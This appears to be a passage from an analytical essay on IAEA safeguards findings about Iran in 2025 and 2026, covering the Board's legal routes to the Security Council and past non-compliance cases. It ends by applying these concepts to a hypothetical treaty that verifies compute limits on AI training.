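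Splitting the finding was sensible, because a single conclusion for the whole country would have either ignored good evidence from the facilities that inspectors reached or hidden the lack of evidence from the others. But the positive half is much less important. It covers a power station, small research reactors, laboratories and a waste store. The other half covers three enrichment plants and, as the Board noted in June 2026, a large amount of highly enriched uranium.

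The new plant at Isfahan fits neither category. Iran declared it, but the Agency doesn't know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material. In February 2026 Iran told the Agency that the plant had also come under attack. The Agency offered to examine the design information at the headquarters of Iran's atomic energy organisation in Tehran, so no one would have had to enter a bombed site. By November the Agency still had not inspected the plant and said it was "increasingly concerned".

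That phrase comes from the Agency's confidential report of 13 November 2026, which several news organisations saw. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* quotes the Agency as writing that it "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material in Iran. This is broader than the split finding for 2025 because it makes no exception for the unaffected facilities. If inspectors reach only Bushehr for the rest of the year, the positive part of the 2026 finding could well shrink.

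The double negative is not by itself proof that anyone diverted material to weapons, as the Iranian news site Tabnak, which published the report in Persian, pointed out. But it is easy to misread as an accusation. There is little outside evidence, and without a measurement of the uranium it doesn't settle whether any was diverted. In June 2026 Grossi described a "widespread impression" that the uranium was still where it had been before the attacks. In October he said there was no sign of Iran trying to repair or rebuild its damaged facilities, according to the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat.

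### Did the attacks excuse Iran?

Iran argues that it cannot carry out normal safeguards while other countries bomb its nuclear sites and threaten to do so again. In the November report, the Agency relayed Iran's position that talks on restarting inspections could not proceed under such threats (see also Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). Iran also said it was firmly committed to full implementation once conditions allow, according to the Russian outlet The Insider.

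Iran also worries about what happens to the information it gives inspectors. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that Iran accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for their strikes. The article notes that military action has twice followed IAEA findings. The Board found Iran in non-compliance the day before Israel's first strike in June 2025, and the Agency issued a critical report the day before the attacks of 28 February 2026. A government in Iran's position has good reason to hesitate before writing down where its uranium is, even though this timing does not show that the findings caused the attacks. The United States has also offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work. Grossi responded with a letter assuring Iran that his inspectors would try to protect confidential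 information.

The Agency replies that the safeguards agreement remains in force and that Iran cannot suspend it under any circumstances. It accepts that the attacks created an "unprecedented situation" and has offered some flexibility about how inspectors return. In November 2026 Grossi proposed "technical and gradual measures", which he hoped would also build confidence for a wider agreement.

The strength of Iran's argument depends on which obligation it wants to escape. The argument is strongest for inspections inside the struck facilities and weaker for the report on the material there. Iran could write that report without letting anyone into a damaged building, although an enemy who obtained it could use it to choose targets. The argument is weakest for the undamaged facilities. In spring 2026 Iran reported several attacks on the Bushehr site, and satellite images showed damage to a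 structure about 350 metres from the reactor. Inspectors still worked there for three days in June with Iran's cooperation, which shows that an attack on a site, or the threat of another, does not always make inspection impossible.

Even if Iran's excuse were entirely valid, the Agency could not conclude that the uranium had stayed in peaceful use. The excuse bears on whether Iran has broken its agreement, but it gives inspectors no new information about the material. The Board, which referred Iran to the Security Council in September, has to judge the excuse.

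The standoff continued in the days after the November report. On 15 November Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said that inspectors would not reach the damaged facilities until the war had ended permanently and Iran's conditions were met, Asharq Al-Awsat reported. At the Board meeting four days later, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, answered that blaming Iran for the disruption reversed cause and effect, according to the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV (*Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026).

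The dispute could still get worse. On 12 November Iran's Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, urged the leadership to consider leaving the NPT. Iran's safeguards agreement lasts only while Iran belongs to the treaty, so if Iran withdrew, the Agency could no longer cite the agreement in its replies to Iran.

### Ukraine and North Korea

War also keeps inspectors from some nuclear material in Ukraine, but Ukraine's government wants them to see it. As the EEAS noted, this lack of access again prevented the IAEA from drawing the broader conclusion for Ukraine for 2025, but Ukraine kept the declared-material conclusion.

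This result is a little strange because the material inspectors could not check was declared, which should cast doubt on the narrower conclusion first. In Iran, the IAEA drew no conclusion at all about the declared material it could not verify.

The EU and Australia both praised the Agency's work in Ukraine in their speeches to the Board, but neither explained the difference. The type of material probably explains part of it. Iran's unverified stock includes highly enriched uranium, while Ukraine's power reactors run on low-enriched uranium, for which the Agency's goal allows much more time to detect diversion. Cooperation must also help. Australia credits verification on the ground with enabling the Agency to draw its conclusion for Ukraine.

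These are reasonable grounds for treating the two countries differently. But as a result, the Secretariat can conclude that a country's declared material "remained in peaceful activities" in a year when inspectors could not check all of it, and anyone reading only that standard sentence would assume they had checked everything.

North Korea is a much simpler case because the IAEA applies no safeguards there and so has no basis for a conclusion. The country announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003, expelled the inspectors for the last time in 2009, and has carried out six nuclear tests. The IAEA leaflet *Safeguards in 2025* lists readiness to return among the year's priorities, "if and when requested". North Korea is known to have nuclear weapons even without a safeguards conclusion, but it is missing from the yearly totals for much the same formal reason as Equatorial Guinea, which is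 that inspectors are not working in either country.

### One phrase for obstruction, war and paperwork

A missing conclusion is less worrying the more easily an innocent state could end up without one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance that a state has diverted material, and that if it has, it will refuse inspectors 95% of the time. How much a refusal should raise the 10% estimate then depends on how likely an innocent state would be to refuse in the same circumstances.

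| Why inspectors have no access | Chance that an innocent state would be in this position | Chance of diversion, given no access |
|---|---|---|
| The state refuses in peacetime | 5% | 68% |
| The state refuses under threat of attack | 60% | 15% |
| An old protocol suspends inspections | 100% | 10% |

A peacetime refusal is alarming because few innocent states would refuse. Many would refuse under threat of attack, so a refusal then raises the estimate only from 10% to 15%. An old protocol keeps inspectors out whether or not the state has diverted anything, so the lack of access in the last row is not evidence either way.

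Iran is hard to place in this table. Even an innocent state might refuse after such attacks, but the Board had already found that Iran had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material. A sensible starting estimate for Iran might therefore be higher than 10%. The amount of material also matters, because a modest chance that Iran has diverted part of a stock of ten significant quantities is more serious than a larger chance that another state has diverted a few grams.

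"No conclusion" doesn't indicate the cause or how serious it is, so the Agency has to describe both separately. On Iran, its language has become stronger. In November 2025 the IAEA called the unverified highly enriched uranium "a matter of serious concern". By June 2026 it was calling its lack of access "a matter of proliferation concern". That November, it called its lack of information and access "a matter of serious proliferation concern", as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. For Ukraine, by contrast, the Agency found no indications that would raise a proliferation concern.

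The added term separates the two wars well enough. In the reports on Iran, it describes the danger of not knowing where the uranium is and does not mean the Agency has seen signs of diversion. But unlike a significant quantity, "proliferation concern" has no number attached, so readers can only compare each report's wording with that of the last. Between June and November 2026, the estimated stock stayed the same and inspectors still could not reach it. The word "serious" may reflect the extra five months, Iran's harder position or something else the Agency had learned.

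Similar wording can also refer to different material. On 12 June 2025, the day before the first strikes, the Board found that the Agency was "not able to verify that there has been no diversion". Inspectors still had access to the declared stock then, so the Board must mainly have meant undeclared material. Seventeen months later, the Agency used nearly the same words about declared material that it could no longer find.

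When the IAEA does not say why it could not reach a conclusion, governments and the press tend to supply a cause. The four Western governments attribute the gap to Iranian obstruction. Iran's Mehr news agency complained that Grossi had discussed the uranium stocks with the Board without mentioning the American and Israeli war. Both accounts are incomplete. Attacks stopped the inspections in June 2025 and again in February 2026, and in between Iran ended the Cairo agreement and withheld a report that it could have written in an office in Tehran.

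## Who declares a breach, and what follows from each finding?

A missing safeguards conclusion has no legal effect by itself. The Board of Governors decides whether a state has broken its safeguards agreement and whether the Agency will report the state to the UN Security Council.

### Routes to the Security Council

The older route is Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute. Inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. The Board "shall" call on the state to remedy the breach at once, and "shall" report the breach to all IAEA members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state doesn't correct it within a reasonable time, the Board may cut off the IAEA's assistance, and the Agency may suspend the state's rights as a member.

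The article also makes inspectors responsible for determining whether a state complies. The Board still makes the final decision, because it has to act on non-compliance "which it finds to have occurred".

The second route is Article 19 of a comprehensive safeguards agreement (CSA). The Board may make the same reports if it concludes that inspectors cannot verify the absence of any diversion of material that should be under safeguards. The Board can therefore report a state to the Security Council without proof that the state diverted nuclear material.

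John Carlson explains the origin of this article in *Reflections on the meaning of "diversion" and "non-compliance"* (2022), drawing on a 1984 review by American participants in the negotiations. The negotiators doubted that the Agency could ever prove diversion, since a government building a weapon would hide the evidence. They wanted the Board to be able to act on strong suspicion once it had exhausted its other options.

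Read literally, though, Article 19 would cover most states with a CSA. In 2025, 107 of the 182 did not have the broader conclusion, so the Agency had not concluded that they were free of undeclared material. They included Mexico and Vanuatu, which nobody proposes to report to the Security Council. The article therefore requires the Board, before reporting a state, to consider how much assurance the safeguards already applied have given and to allow the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it. Under Article 18, the Board can also tell a state that a particular step is "essential and urgent". If the state refuses, the case for a report is much stronger.

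A third provision, Article III.B.4 of the Statute, covers questions that fall within the Security Council's responsibility for peace and security.

| Provision | What the Board has to find | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Article XII.C of the Statute | The state is in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement | The Board "shall report" it |
| Article 19 of a CSA | The Agency cannot verify that there has been no diversion | The Board "may" report it |
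| Article III.B.4 of the Statute | The case raises questions for the Security Council | The Agency notifies the Council |

### The Board's seven findings

Carlson counts six states that the Board had reported for non-compliance by 2022. The Board's June 2025 finding was its seventh overall and its second on Iran.

| Finding | Main evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | Undeclared material and a secret weapons programme, exposed after the Gulf War | The Security Council condemned the breach and demanded full disclosure |
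| Romania, 1992 | Plutonium that the communist government had secretly separated in 1985 | The Board reported the case for information, and the Council took no action |
| North Korea, 1993 | Inconsistencies in its first declaration, and refusal to admit inspectors to two sites | The Council called on it to honour its agreement; it announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003 |
| Libya, 2004 | A secret weapons programme that Libya itself disclosed | The Board reported the case for information, and the Council welcomed Libya's decision to disarm |
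| Iran, 2005 | Many years of undeclared nuclear work, including enrichment | The Board reported Iran in 2006, and the Council passed six resolutions by 2010, four of them with sanctions |
| Syria, 2011 | A building destroyed in 2007 that was very likely an undeclared reactor | The Board reported Syria, and the Council took no action |
| Iran, 2025 | Failure to cooperate over undeclared material and sites | The Board reported Iran in September 2026, and the Council met in October |

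The Board first found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 but waited more than four months to report it to the UN Security Council. Carlson dates the case to 2006, the year of the report.

The outcomes vary so much because the Board can only report a state to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block action against it. The state's attitude matters too. Romania and Libya had disclosed their past programmes and invited inspectors in, so the report was close to a formality. Syria had done neither, but the Council took no action against it either.

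### South Korea and the Board's discretion

In 2004 South Korea disclosed that its scientists had enriched uranium with lasers in 2000 and separated plutonium in the early 1980s. It had not declared either experiment. The amounts were tiny, about 200 milligrams of uranium and less than a gram of plutonium, but some of the uranium had reached 77% enrichment. The Board treated the failures as serious but made no finding of non-compliance. Between 2005 and 2008 the Board considered Egypt's undeclared material and activities and responded the same way.

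Carlson defends this outcome. He argues that non-compliance means a material breach, one that undermines the purpose of the agreement, and that an undeclared experiment may or may not be one. The Board has to ask what kind of material was involved, how much there was, and whether the work fits a plausible route to a weapon. In South Korea and Egypt he sees poor training, national regulators without enough independence, and a weak safeguards culture, all bureaucratic faults that can be corrected without the Security Council.

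Pierre Goldschmidt, who headed the Agency's safeguards department at the time, has argued that politics influenced the South Korean decision too much and that the decision set a bad precedent. If the Board excuses a friendly country for secretly enriching uranium, an unfriendly one will ask for the same treatment.

Romania's case strengthens Goldschmidt's complaint. Romania had separated about a tenth of a gram of plutonium, less than South Korea had, and its new government also came forward voluntarily, but the Board still found non-compliance. One difference is that the Romanian finding concerned a government that had already fallen, so it embarrassed almost nobody in office. A finding against South Korea would have embarrassed an American ally while governments were trying to build a case against Iran. This doesn't prove that politics decided either case, but the size of the breach and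 the state's openness don't explain the different outcomes.

Lawyers also disagree about what the Board must do once it has found non-compliance. Article XII.C uses "shall", while Article 19 uses "may". Carlson argues that the negotiators used "may" to confirm that the Board could make a finding on the basis of sufficient suspicion, not to let it make a finding without reporting it.

Carlson's reading fits the history he cites, but it blurs a distinction in the text. If Article 19 only described another way to find non-compliance, the Board would not need to mention it separately. Yet in its 2025 resolution on Iran, the Board made one finding under Article XII.C and "also" made one under Article 19, as if they were different. The evidence for the negotiators' intent is also second-hand. The official records are not public, and Carlson uses a review written by American officials, although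 participants from other countries checked it.

Both sides can agree that the Board has a lot of discretion earlier, when it decides whether a failure amounts to non-compliance. South Korea avoided a report because the Board never made a finding of non-compliance, which would have required one.

### How much proof does the Board need?

Neither the Statute nor the standard CSA sets a standard of proof. Carlson suggests the balance of probabilities, which he describes as usual in international fact-finding. Under that standard, the Board would have to think diversion more likely than not. It could not conclude that a state had diverted uranium just because nobody knows where the uranium went.

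He applies different tests to other kinds of breach.

| Possible breach | What would justify a finding, on Carlson's account |
|---|---|
| Diversion | The evidence makes diversion more likely than not |
| Undeclared material or activities | The state fails to show that the omission was unrelated to diversion |
| Refusal to cooperate | The state prevents the Agency from doing its job and makes no good-faith effort to find another way |

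When a state has left material undeclared, the burden shifts to the state to explain the omission. That seems fair, since the state knows why it left the material out and the inspectors don't. An undeclared enrichment plant would be so hard to explain innocently that the Board could conclude diversion was the most likely reason for it. If a state refuses to cooperate, the Board doesn't have to reach any view on diversion, because the refusal is itself a serious breach.

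The invented example in the previous section shows how much the choice of test matters. A refusal in peacetime raised the chance of diversion to 68%, while a refusal under threat of attack raised it to 15%. Only the peacetime refusal would justify a finding of diversion on the balance of probabilities. But in both cases the Agency "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion", so the Board could consider a report under Article 19.

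Iran wants a much stricter standard. In a note that the Agency circulated as *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Iran argued that there was no evidence of diversion to military purposes, and that the Agency should rely only on "verified, credible, and non-controversial sources". It is reasonable to require credible sources, but requiring non-controversial ones would let an accused government exclude any source by disputing it.

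The lack of agreed definitions gives the Board flexibility in complicated cases, but Carlson worries that inconsistency will damage the credibility of safeguards. He recommends that the IAEA and its members settle on what "diversion" and "non-compliance" mean. This will probably not happen soon, because the governments that benefit from the flexibility would have to agree to give some of it up.

### What the Board found about Iran in 2025

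The second finding on Iran began with an investigation of old sites. In November 2024 the Board asked the Director General for a full assessment of possible undeclared nuclear material in Iran, which the IAEA issued on 31 May 2025. He concluded that Iran had failed to declare material and activities at three places, Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad, which had been part of an organised programme that ran until the early 2000s. Iran then stored leftover material or heavily contaminated equipment at Turquzabad from 2009 until 2018, and the IAEA did not know where it went afterwards. Some uranium from metal-making experiments at a laboratory in the 1990s was also missing from the accounts.

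On 12 June 2025 the Board adopted a resolution that used all three legal provisions (reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, 2026). It found that Iran's "many failures" since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material and sites constituted non-compliance under Article XII.C. It also found, under Article 19, that the Agency could not verify that there had been no diversion. Finally, it found that the Director General's inability to provide assurance that the programme was exclusively peaceful raised questions for the Security Council.

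The Board accused Iran of failing to cooperate, not of diverting material to a weapon, so Iran's reply that nobody had shown any diversion did not address the accusation.

In the same resolution, the Board also put off deciding "the timing and content" of the report, and it did not send one for another fifteen months.

| Date | Vote (for, against, abstaining) | What the Board did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | 19, 3, 11 | Found non-compliance and inability to verify, and postponed the report |
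| 20 November 2025 | 19, 3, 12 | Asked for regular reports on Iran's uranium and compliance |
| 10 June 2026 | 21, 3, 10 | Recalled the 2025 finding and repeated the Article 19 finding |
| 9 September 2026 | 23, 3, 8 | Reported Iran to the Security Council |

JURIST's *International Atomic Energy Agency demands Iran disclose nuclear status* gives the November vote count. Russia and China voted against all four resolutions, joined by Burkina Faso in June 2025 and by Niger in the other three votes.

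The Board made the finding in the third paragraph of its June 2025 resolution, which it adopted before Iran's facilities were bombed. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) mistakenly dates the finding to June 2026 and presents it as a result of Iran's refusal to admit inspectors to the bombed facilities. In the resolution that the IAEA released on 10 June 2026, the Board recalls the earlier finding in one paragraph but makes no new finding under Article XII.C.

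The Board's finding concerned uranium traces and old sites that the Agency had been asking about since 2019. The wrong date makes it look as though the Board punished Iran for keeping inspectors out of places that other countries had just attacked.

The June 2026 resolution did add a second complaint, that Iran had not given the Agency what it needed to verify the declared uranium. The Board regretted this as part of Iran's "continued failure" to remedy its non-compliance. In the preamble, the Board cited the Safeguards Implementation Report for 2025, in which the Secretariat had been unable to draw a conclusion about that uranium. The Secretariat had not accused Iran of anything in that statement, but the Board used it as one of its reasons for criticising Iran and for repeating that the Agency could not verify the absence of diversion. So "no conclusion" can have consequences for a state,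 provided that the Board takes it up.

### Why the report took fifteen months

The Board's resolution of 9 September 2026 had a narrow purpose. According to bne IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026), it asked the Director General to send the Security Council and the General Assembly three resolutions (the new one and those of June 2025 and June 2026) and his latest report. It also renewed the Board's demands for cooperation and backed a diplomatic settlement.

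France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States proposed it, with 13 other countries as co-sponsors. In their joint speech, published by the UK government, they called the report a "mandatory obligation" under the Statute. They also said the Board had deferred that obligation five times, in June, September and November 2025 and in March and June 2026, to give Iran more time.

Postponing the report five times is somewhat hard to reconcile with a mandatory duty to make it. The sponsors' position makes sense only if the Board must report but may choose when, and Article XII.C does not set a deadline. A government could still object that if the Board can defer the report at every meeting, reporting is optional in practice.

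The practical case for waiting was that an unsent report gave Iran a reason to cooperate, and sending it would remove that incentive. The sponsors concluded that patience had not worked. But two rounds of attacks took place during those fifteen months, so the period was a poor test of whether delay can persuade a state to cooperate.

Resolutions can also make a state less cooperative. JNS's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran nuclear reporting* notes that Iran had answered earlier ones by expanding its nuclear work or restricting inspectors. Iran ended the Cairo agreement on inspections on the day the Board voted in November 2025. It also claims that the Board's resolution of November 2024 wrecked an understanding with the Director General about its highly enriched uranium. Iran had an obvious interest in blaming the Board, but the pattern is clear enough that governments should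 expect to lose some access when they vote for a resolution.

### The objections of Iran, Russia and China

Iran's first objection is that the Agency relied on documents from Israel, which Iran calls a "staunch enemy". It says photographs from such a source prove nothing. It also argues that the Board closed these questions in December 2015, when the Board ended its consideration of Iran's past nuclear work. Iran attributes the uranium particles to sabotage.

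Some of Iran's objections have merit. Iran could hardly be expected to accept Israeli documents it had no chance to examine, and it complained that the Agency had raised several allegations for the first time in the 2025 report. But the particles are physical evidence, and the Board's finding rests largely on Iran's failure to explain them. The Board's 2015 decision could not settle the meaning of evidence that inspectors obtained later. Sabotage is possible in principle, and Carlson would require the Agency to investigate it seriously. But Iran weakened this explanation when it reported in May 2025, six years after the questions began, that its security services had only "recently" found clues.

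The second objection came after the bombing. Esmaeil Baghaei, the foreign ministry's spokesperson, argued that Iran had not been in non-compliance because the alleged violations resulted from the attacks, bne IntelliNews reported. That cannot be true of the June 2025 finding, which came before the attacks. The objection has more force against what the Board added in 2026. Reza Najafi, Iran's ambassador, told the Board that safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible".

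Safeguards agreements already have a procedure for this situation. If unusual circumstances limit access for a long time, the state and the Agency must promptly arrange another way for inspectors to do their work. According to Carlson, nobody had invoked this procedure by 2022. He accepts that a serious safety problem can excuse a temporary lack of access, but treats it as a refusal if the state makes no good-faith effort to find an alternative. The Cairo agreement could have served as such an arrangement, so Iran weakened its safety argument by ending it.

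Baghaei also disputed that the referral expressed an international consensus, since about a third of the Board had not supported it. His figure is correct. The Washington Examiner's *IAEA reports Iran nuclear program to UN Security Council* reported that three of the 35 members voted against, eight abstained and one did not vote, for a total of 12. His objection is a fair political point, but the Board decides such questions by majority, and the majority was large.

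On the day of the vote, Russia, China and Iran argued in a joint statement that the referral "lacks a legal basis" and would politicise a technical matter. The first claim is hard to reconcile with Article XII.C, unless they reject the finding itself. The second claim is stronger. Whether uranium particles match a declaration is a technical question, but whether to report a state has always been a political decision as well, and the states that wrote the Statute deliberately gave that decision to a Board made up of governments.

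### Did the findings lead to military strikes?

The Board adopted its finding on 12 June 2025, and Israel attacked Iran on 13 June. The order of events does not show what part the finding played in Israel's decision.

At least three explanations fit the two dates. Israel might have attacked because of the finding. It might have already decided to attack and waited for the finding because it offered some diplomatic cover. Or the finding and the attack might have had a common cause, such as Iran's growing stock of highly enriched uranium and the stalled talks with the United States.

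The dates make it less likely that the finding alone prompted the attack. The Board had asked in November 2024 for a report by spring 2025, and its June meeting was a regular one, so governments could predict the vote well in advance. A large air campaign also takes far longer than a day to prepare. President Trump's sixty-day deadline for Iran to reach a deal expired at the same time, which is another possible explanation for the date. The finding may still have affected the timing or made the attack easier to defend.

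The same goes for the Agency's report of 27 February 2026, which came out the day before the next attacks. In November the Board had asked for a report before each of its quarterly meetings, and a meeting was due in March. An attacker could have used that schedule to plan a strike after a critical report, or could have struck just after one by chance.

Cause and effect are much clearer in the other direction. The attacks were one reason the IAEA reached no conclusion, and the Board cited that missing conclusion in June 2026.

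### What the Security Council did with the report

The Board's report brought no new sanctions. The Security Council met on 27 October 2026, and Grossi again asked Iran for information and access. Russia and China tried to block the meeting but lost the agenda vote 11 to 2, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining, according to News' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026).

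Six weeks earlier, on 17 September, the same vote count had produced the opposite result. Eleven members voted to extend the mandate of the experts who monitored sanctions on Iran, two abstained, and Russia and China voted against (Anadolu Agency, *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*, 2026). Permanent members can veto substantive decisions but not procedural ones. So the Western governments can get the Council to discuss Iran whenever they have nine votes, but they cannot get it to act over a Russian or Chinese veto.

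UN sanctions had already returned by another route. Under resolution 2231, which the Security Council adopted in 2015 to endorse the nuclear deal with Iran, any party to the deal could complain of "significant non-performance". Older sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so a single permanent member could restore them by vetoing continued relief. Britain, France and Germany triggered this "snapback" on 28 August 2025 and consider the sanctions to have been in force since 28 September.

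The snapback did not require the Board's agreement or depend on its finding of non-compliance. The three governments complained that Iran had broken limits in the nuclear deal, such as the cap on enrichment. The snapback was the harshest UN consequence for Iran in this period, and it came almost a year before the Board sent its report.

Governments still dispute whether those sanctions are legally in force. Russia and China argue that the Europeans had broken the deal and had no right to use the procedure, and that resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025. The American ambassador, Mike Waltz, responded to the loss of the UN experts by promising an independent panel of several countries to monitor the sanctions, according to The National's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026). Such a panel could publish its findings, but it would have no UN mandate, and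 governments that reject the sanctions would have little reason to help it.

### A reward for a favourable conclusion

Resolution 2231 also gave legal consequences to a favorable finding. In paragraph 6, the Security Council asked the Director General to report as soon as the Agency reached "the Broader Conclusion that all nuclear material in Iran remains in peaceful activities".

That report of the broader conclusion would have lifted some restrictions early. Without it, the limits on arms transfers were due to end five years after the deal's formal adoption in October 2015, and those on missile-related trade after eight years.

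| Restriction | Latest end date | Could the broader conclusion end it sooner? |
|---|---|---|
| Transfers of major conventional arms | October 2020 | Yes |
| Missile-related transfers | October 2023 | Yes |

Inspectors check neither kind of trade. The Council was using the broader conclusion as general evidence that Iran could be trusted, even though the Secretariat does not assess a state's intentions. The link was still understandable, because a missile is more alarming if its owner might have a nuclear warhead to put on it, and an absence of undeclared nuclear activities would make that less likely.

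The main relief from nuclear sanctions depended on an easier test than the broader conclusion, which would have required the Agency to evaluate the whole country. Under the resolution's fifth paragraph, the Agency had to confirm that Iran had taken specific listed steps, such as removing centrifuges. Inspectors could check each step, and the Agency confirmed them in January 2016.

Iran never received the broader conclusion. It applied the additional protocol provisionally from 2016 to 2021, and both deadlines passed on schedule. Five years would have been quick anyway, since Morocco waited at least that long with a much smaller nuclear programme. The reward was therefore probably too distant to influence Iran's behaviour much, and the United States' withdrawal from the deal in 2018 reduced its value further.

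A reward like this also puts pressure on the Secretariat. When arms sales depend on a technical judgement, some governments will push for it to be made early and others will try to prevent it. The fixed deadlines limited that problem, because a delay at the IAEA could prolong the restrictions only until a known date. The Council also wrote that the deal's terms should not set a precedent for other states.

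## What would the same conclusions require under an AI agreement?

No government has yet accepted IAEA-style inspections of AI. In November 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans must stay in charge of major military decisions. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The two countries have also discussed an emergency channel for reporting serious AI incidents, but it was not working by mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

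Any comparison with nuclear safeguards therefore needs a hypothetical agreement. Suppose states ban every training run above 10^26 operations unless an international authority has permitted it. A training run is the long computation that produces an AI model, and an operation is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or multiplication.

The agreement limits computing because it is the easiest ingredient of AI to check. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, point out that chips are physical objects, unlike the other two ingredients, data and algorithms. But a limit on operations is only a stand-in for a limit on dangerous models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adopts such a limit because researchers don't yet understand AI safety well enough to regulate the danger directly.

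The figure of 10^26 is within the range of existing proposals. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight, four of which set a ceiling on training, between 10^24 and 10^27 operations. The lowest ceiling comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. Its draft treaty, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. The paper puts the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 operations, so the hypothetical limit of 10^26 would allow a run 25 times as large.

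### Three findings about chips

Each of the IAEA's three findings about a state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement has a fairly close counterpart.

| The IAEA finds no indication of | An AI inspectorate would find no indication that | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion of declared material | Registered chips have gone missing | Chip register, site inspections |
| Undeclared production at declared facilities | Registered chips carried out a forbidden run | Workload records and ways to check them |
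| Undeclared material or activities in the state | Someone has enough unregistered chips for a forbidden run | Production and sales records, satellite and power data, intelligence, whistleblowers |

Researchers who started from AI arrived at much the same division. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND Corporation working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), separates verifying declared computing from searching for undeclared computing. It then splits the search between known data centres, whose use must be fully accounted for, and hidden ones.

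### How much computing is a significant quantity?

The AI counterpart of a significant quantity would be the amount of computing from which nobody can rule out a forbidden run. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives the formula for the work that a group of chips has done:

operations = peak speed × utilisation × seconds × number of chips

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice, because it spends part of its time waiting for data. Take a chip with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, roughly that of Nvidia's H100, and a utilisation of 40%. In one day it performs

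10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 3.46 × 10^19 operations.

A run of 10^26 operations therefore takes

10^26 ÷ (3.46 × 10^19) ≈ 2.9 million chip-days,

or some 32,000 chips for 90 days.

The unit is chip-days rather than chips, because the same run could take about a year on 8,000 chips or three days on a million. These periods are the closest equivalent to the IAEA's conversion times. Monthly inspectors would have two chances to interrupt a run on 32,000 chips, but a site with a million chips could start and finish a run between visits.

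The estimate also depends on how efficiently the operator uses the chips. At 50% utilisation, the run needs about 26,000 chips for 90 days. Many chips also work about twice as fast with less precise arithmetic, which would cut the number to about 13,000. A cautious inspectorate would assume a skilled operator and set its significant quantity below 2.9 million chip-days.

Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute, that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips. If all of them ran at the speed in the example, they could do about 630 such runs at once. An AI inspectorate would therefore start with far fewer significant quantities to watch than the IAEA.

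### A quantity that shrinks every year

The number would not stay small, because algorithms become more efficient and developers then need less computing to produce a model of a given capability. Scher and colleagues assume that the requirement falls by two-thirds each year. A model that takes 32,000 chips for 90 days today would then take about 10,700 chips after one year and 3,600 after two. Plutonium does not become more explosive over time, but if it did so at the same rate, the significant quantity would fall from 8 kilograms to 2.7 after one year and 0.9 after two.

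The true rate is very uncertain. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated it by placing 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale of capability. They then assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training computing F and the quality of its algorithms b:

C = k log F + b

To find k, which measures how much extra computing helps, they compared models of different sizes within three families of Meta's LLaMA models. The models in each family share the same algorithms and data, so differences in capability should come from computing. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year. The computing needed for a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

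e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6.

The estimates across the three families ranged from 1, meaning no progress, to 50. Ho and colleagues also tracked the models with the best algorithms at each date, whether or not they were the most capable, and got a central estimate of 9, with a range from 3 to 40.

Much of the spread comes from the LLaMA 3.1 family, which implies a yearly factor of 20 on the first measure, while the two older LLaMA families imply 4 or 5. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the higher figure but found no strong reason to drop it. They also had too little data to test whether progress is equally fast for small and large runs, which matters because the agreement only concerns very large ones.

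| Yearly gain in efficiency | Chips for a 90-day run today | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 32,000 | 10,700 | 3,600 | 1,200 |
| 6 times | 32,000 | 5,400 | 890 | 150 |
| 9 times | 32,000 | 3,600 | 400 | 44 |

Progress may also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that a single invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the computing requirement by a factor of 7.2.

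The parties would have to choose between keeping the limit at 10^26 operations and lowering it as algorithms improve. If they kept it, inspectors would face the same task every year, but a clean finding would rule out less and less, because developers could legally build increasingly capable models. If they lowered it, a clean finding would keep its meaning, but inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller groups of chips.

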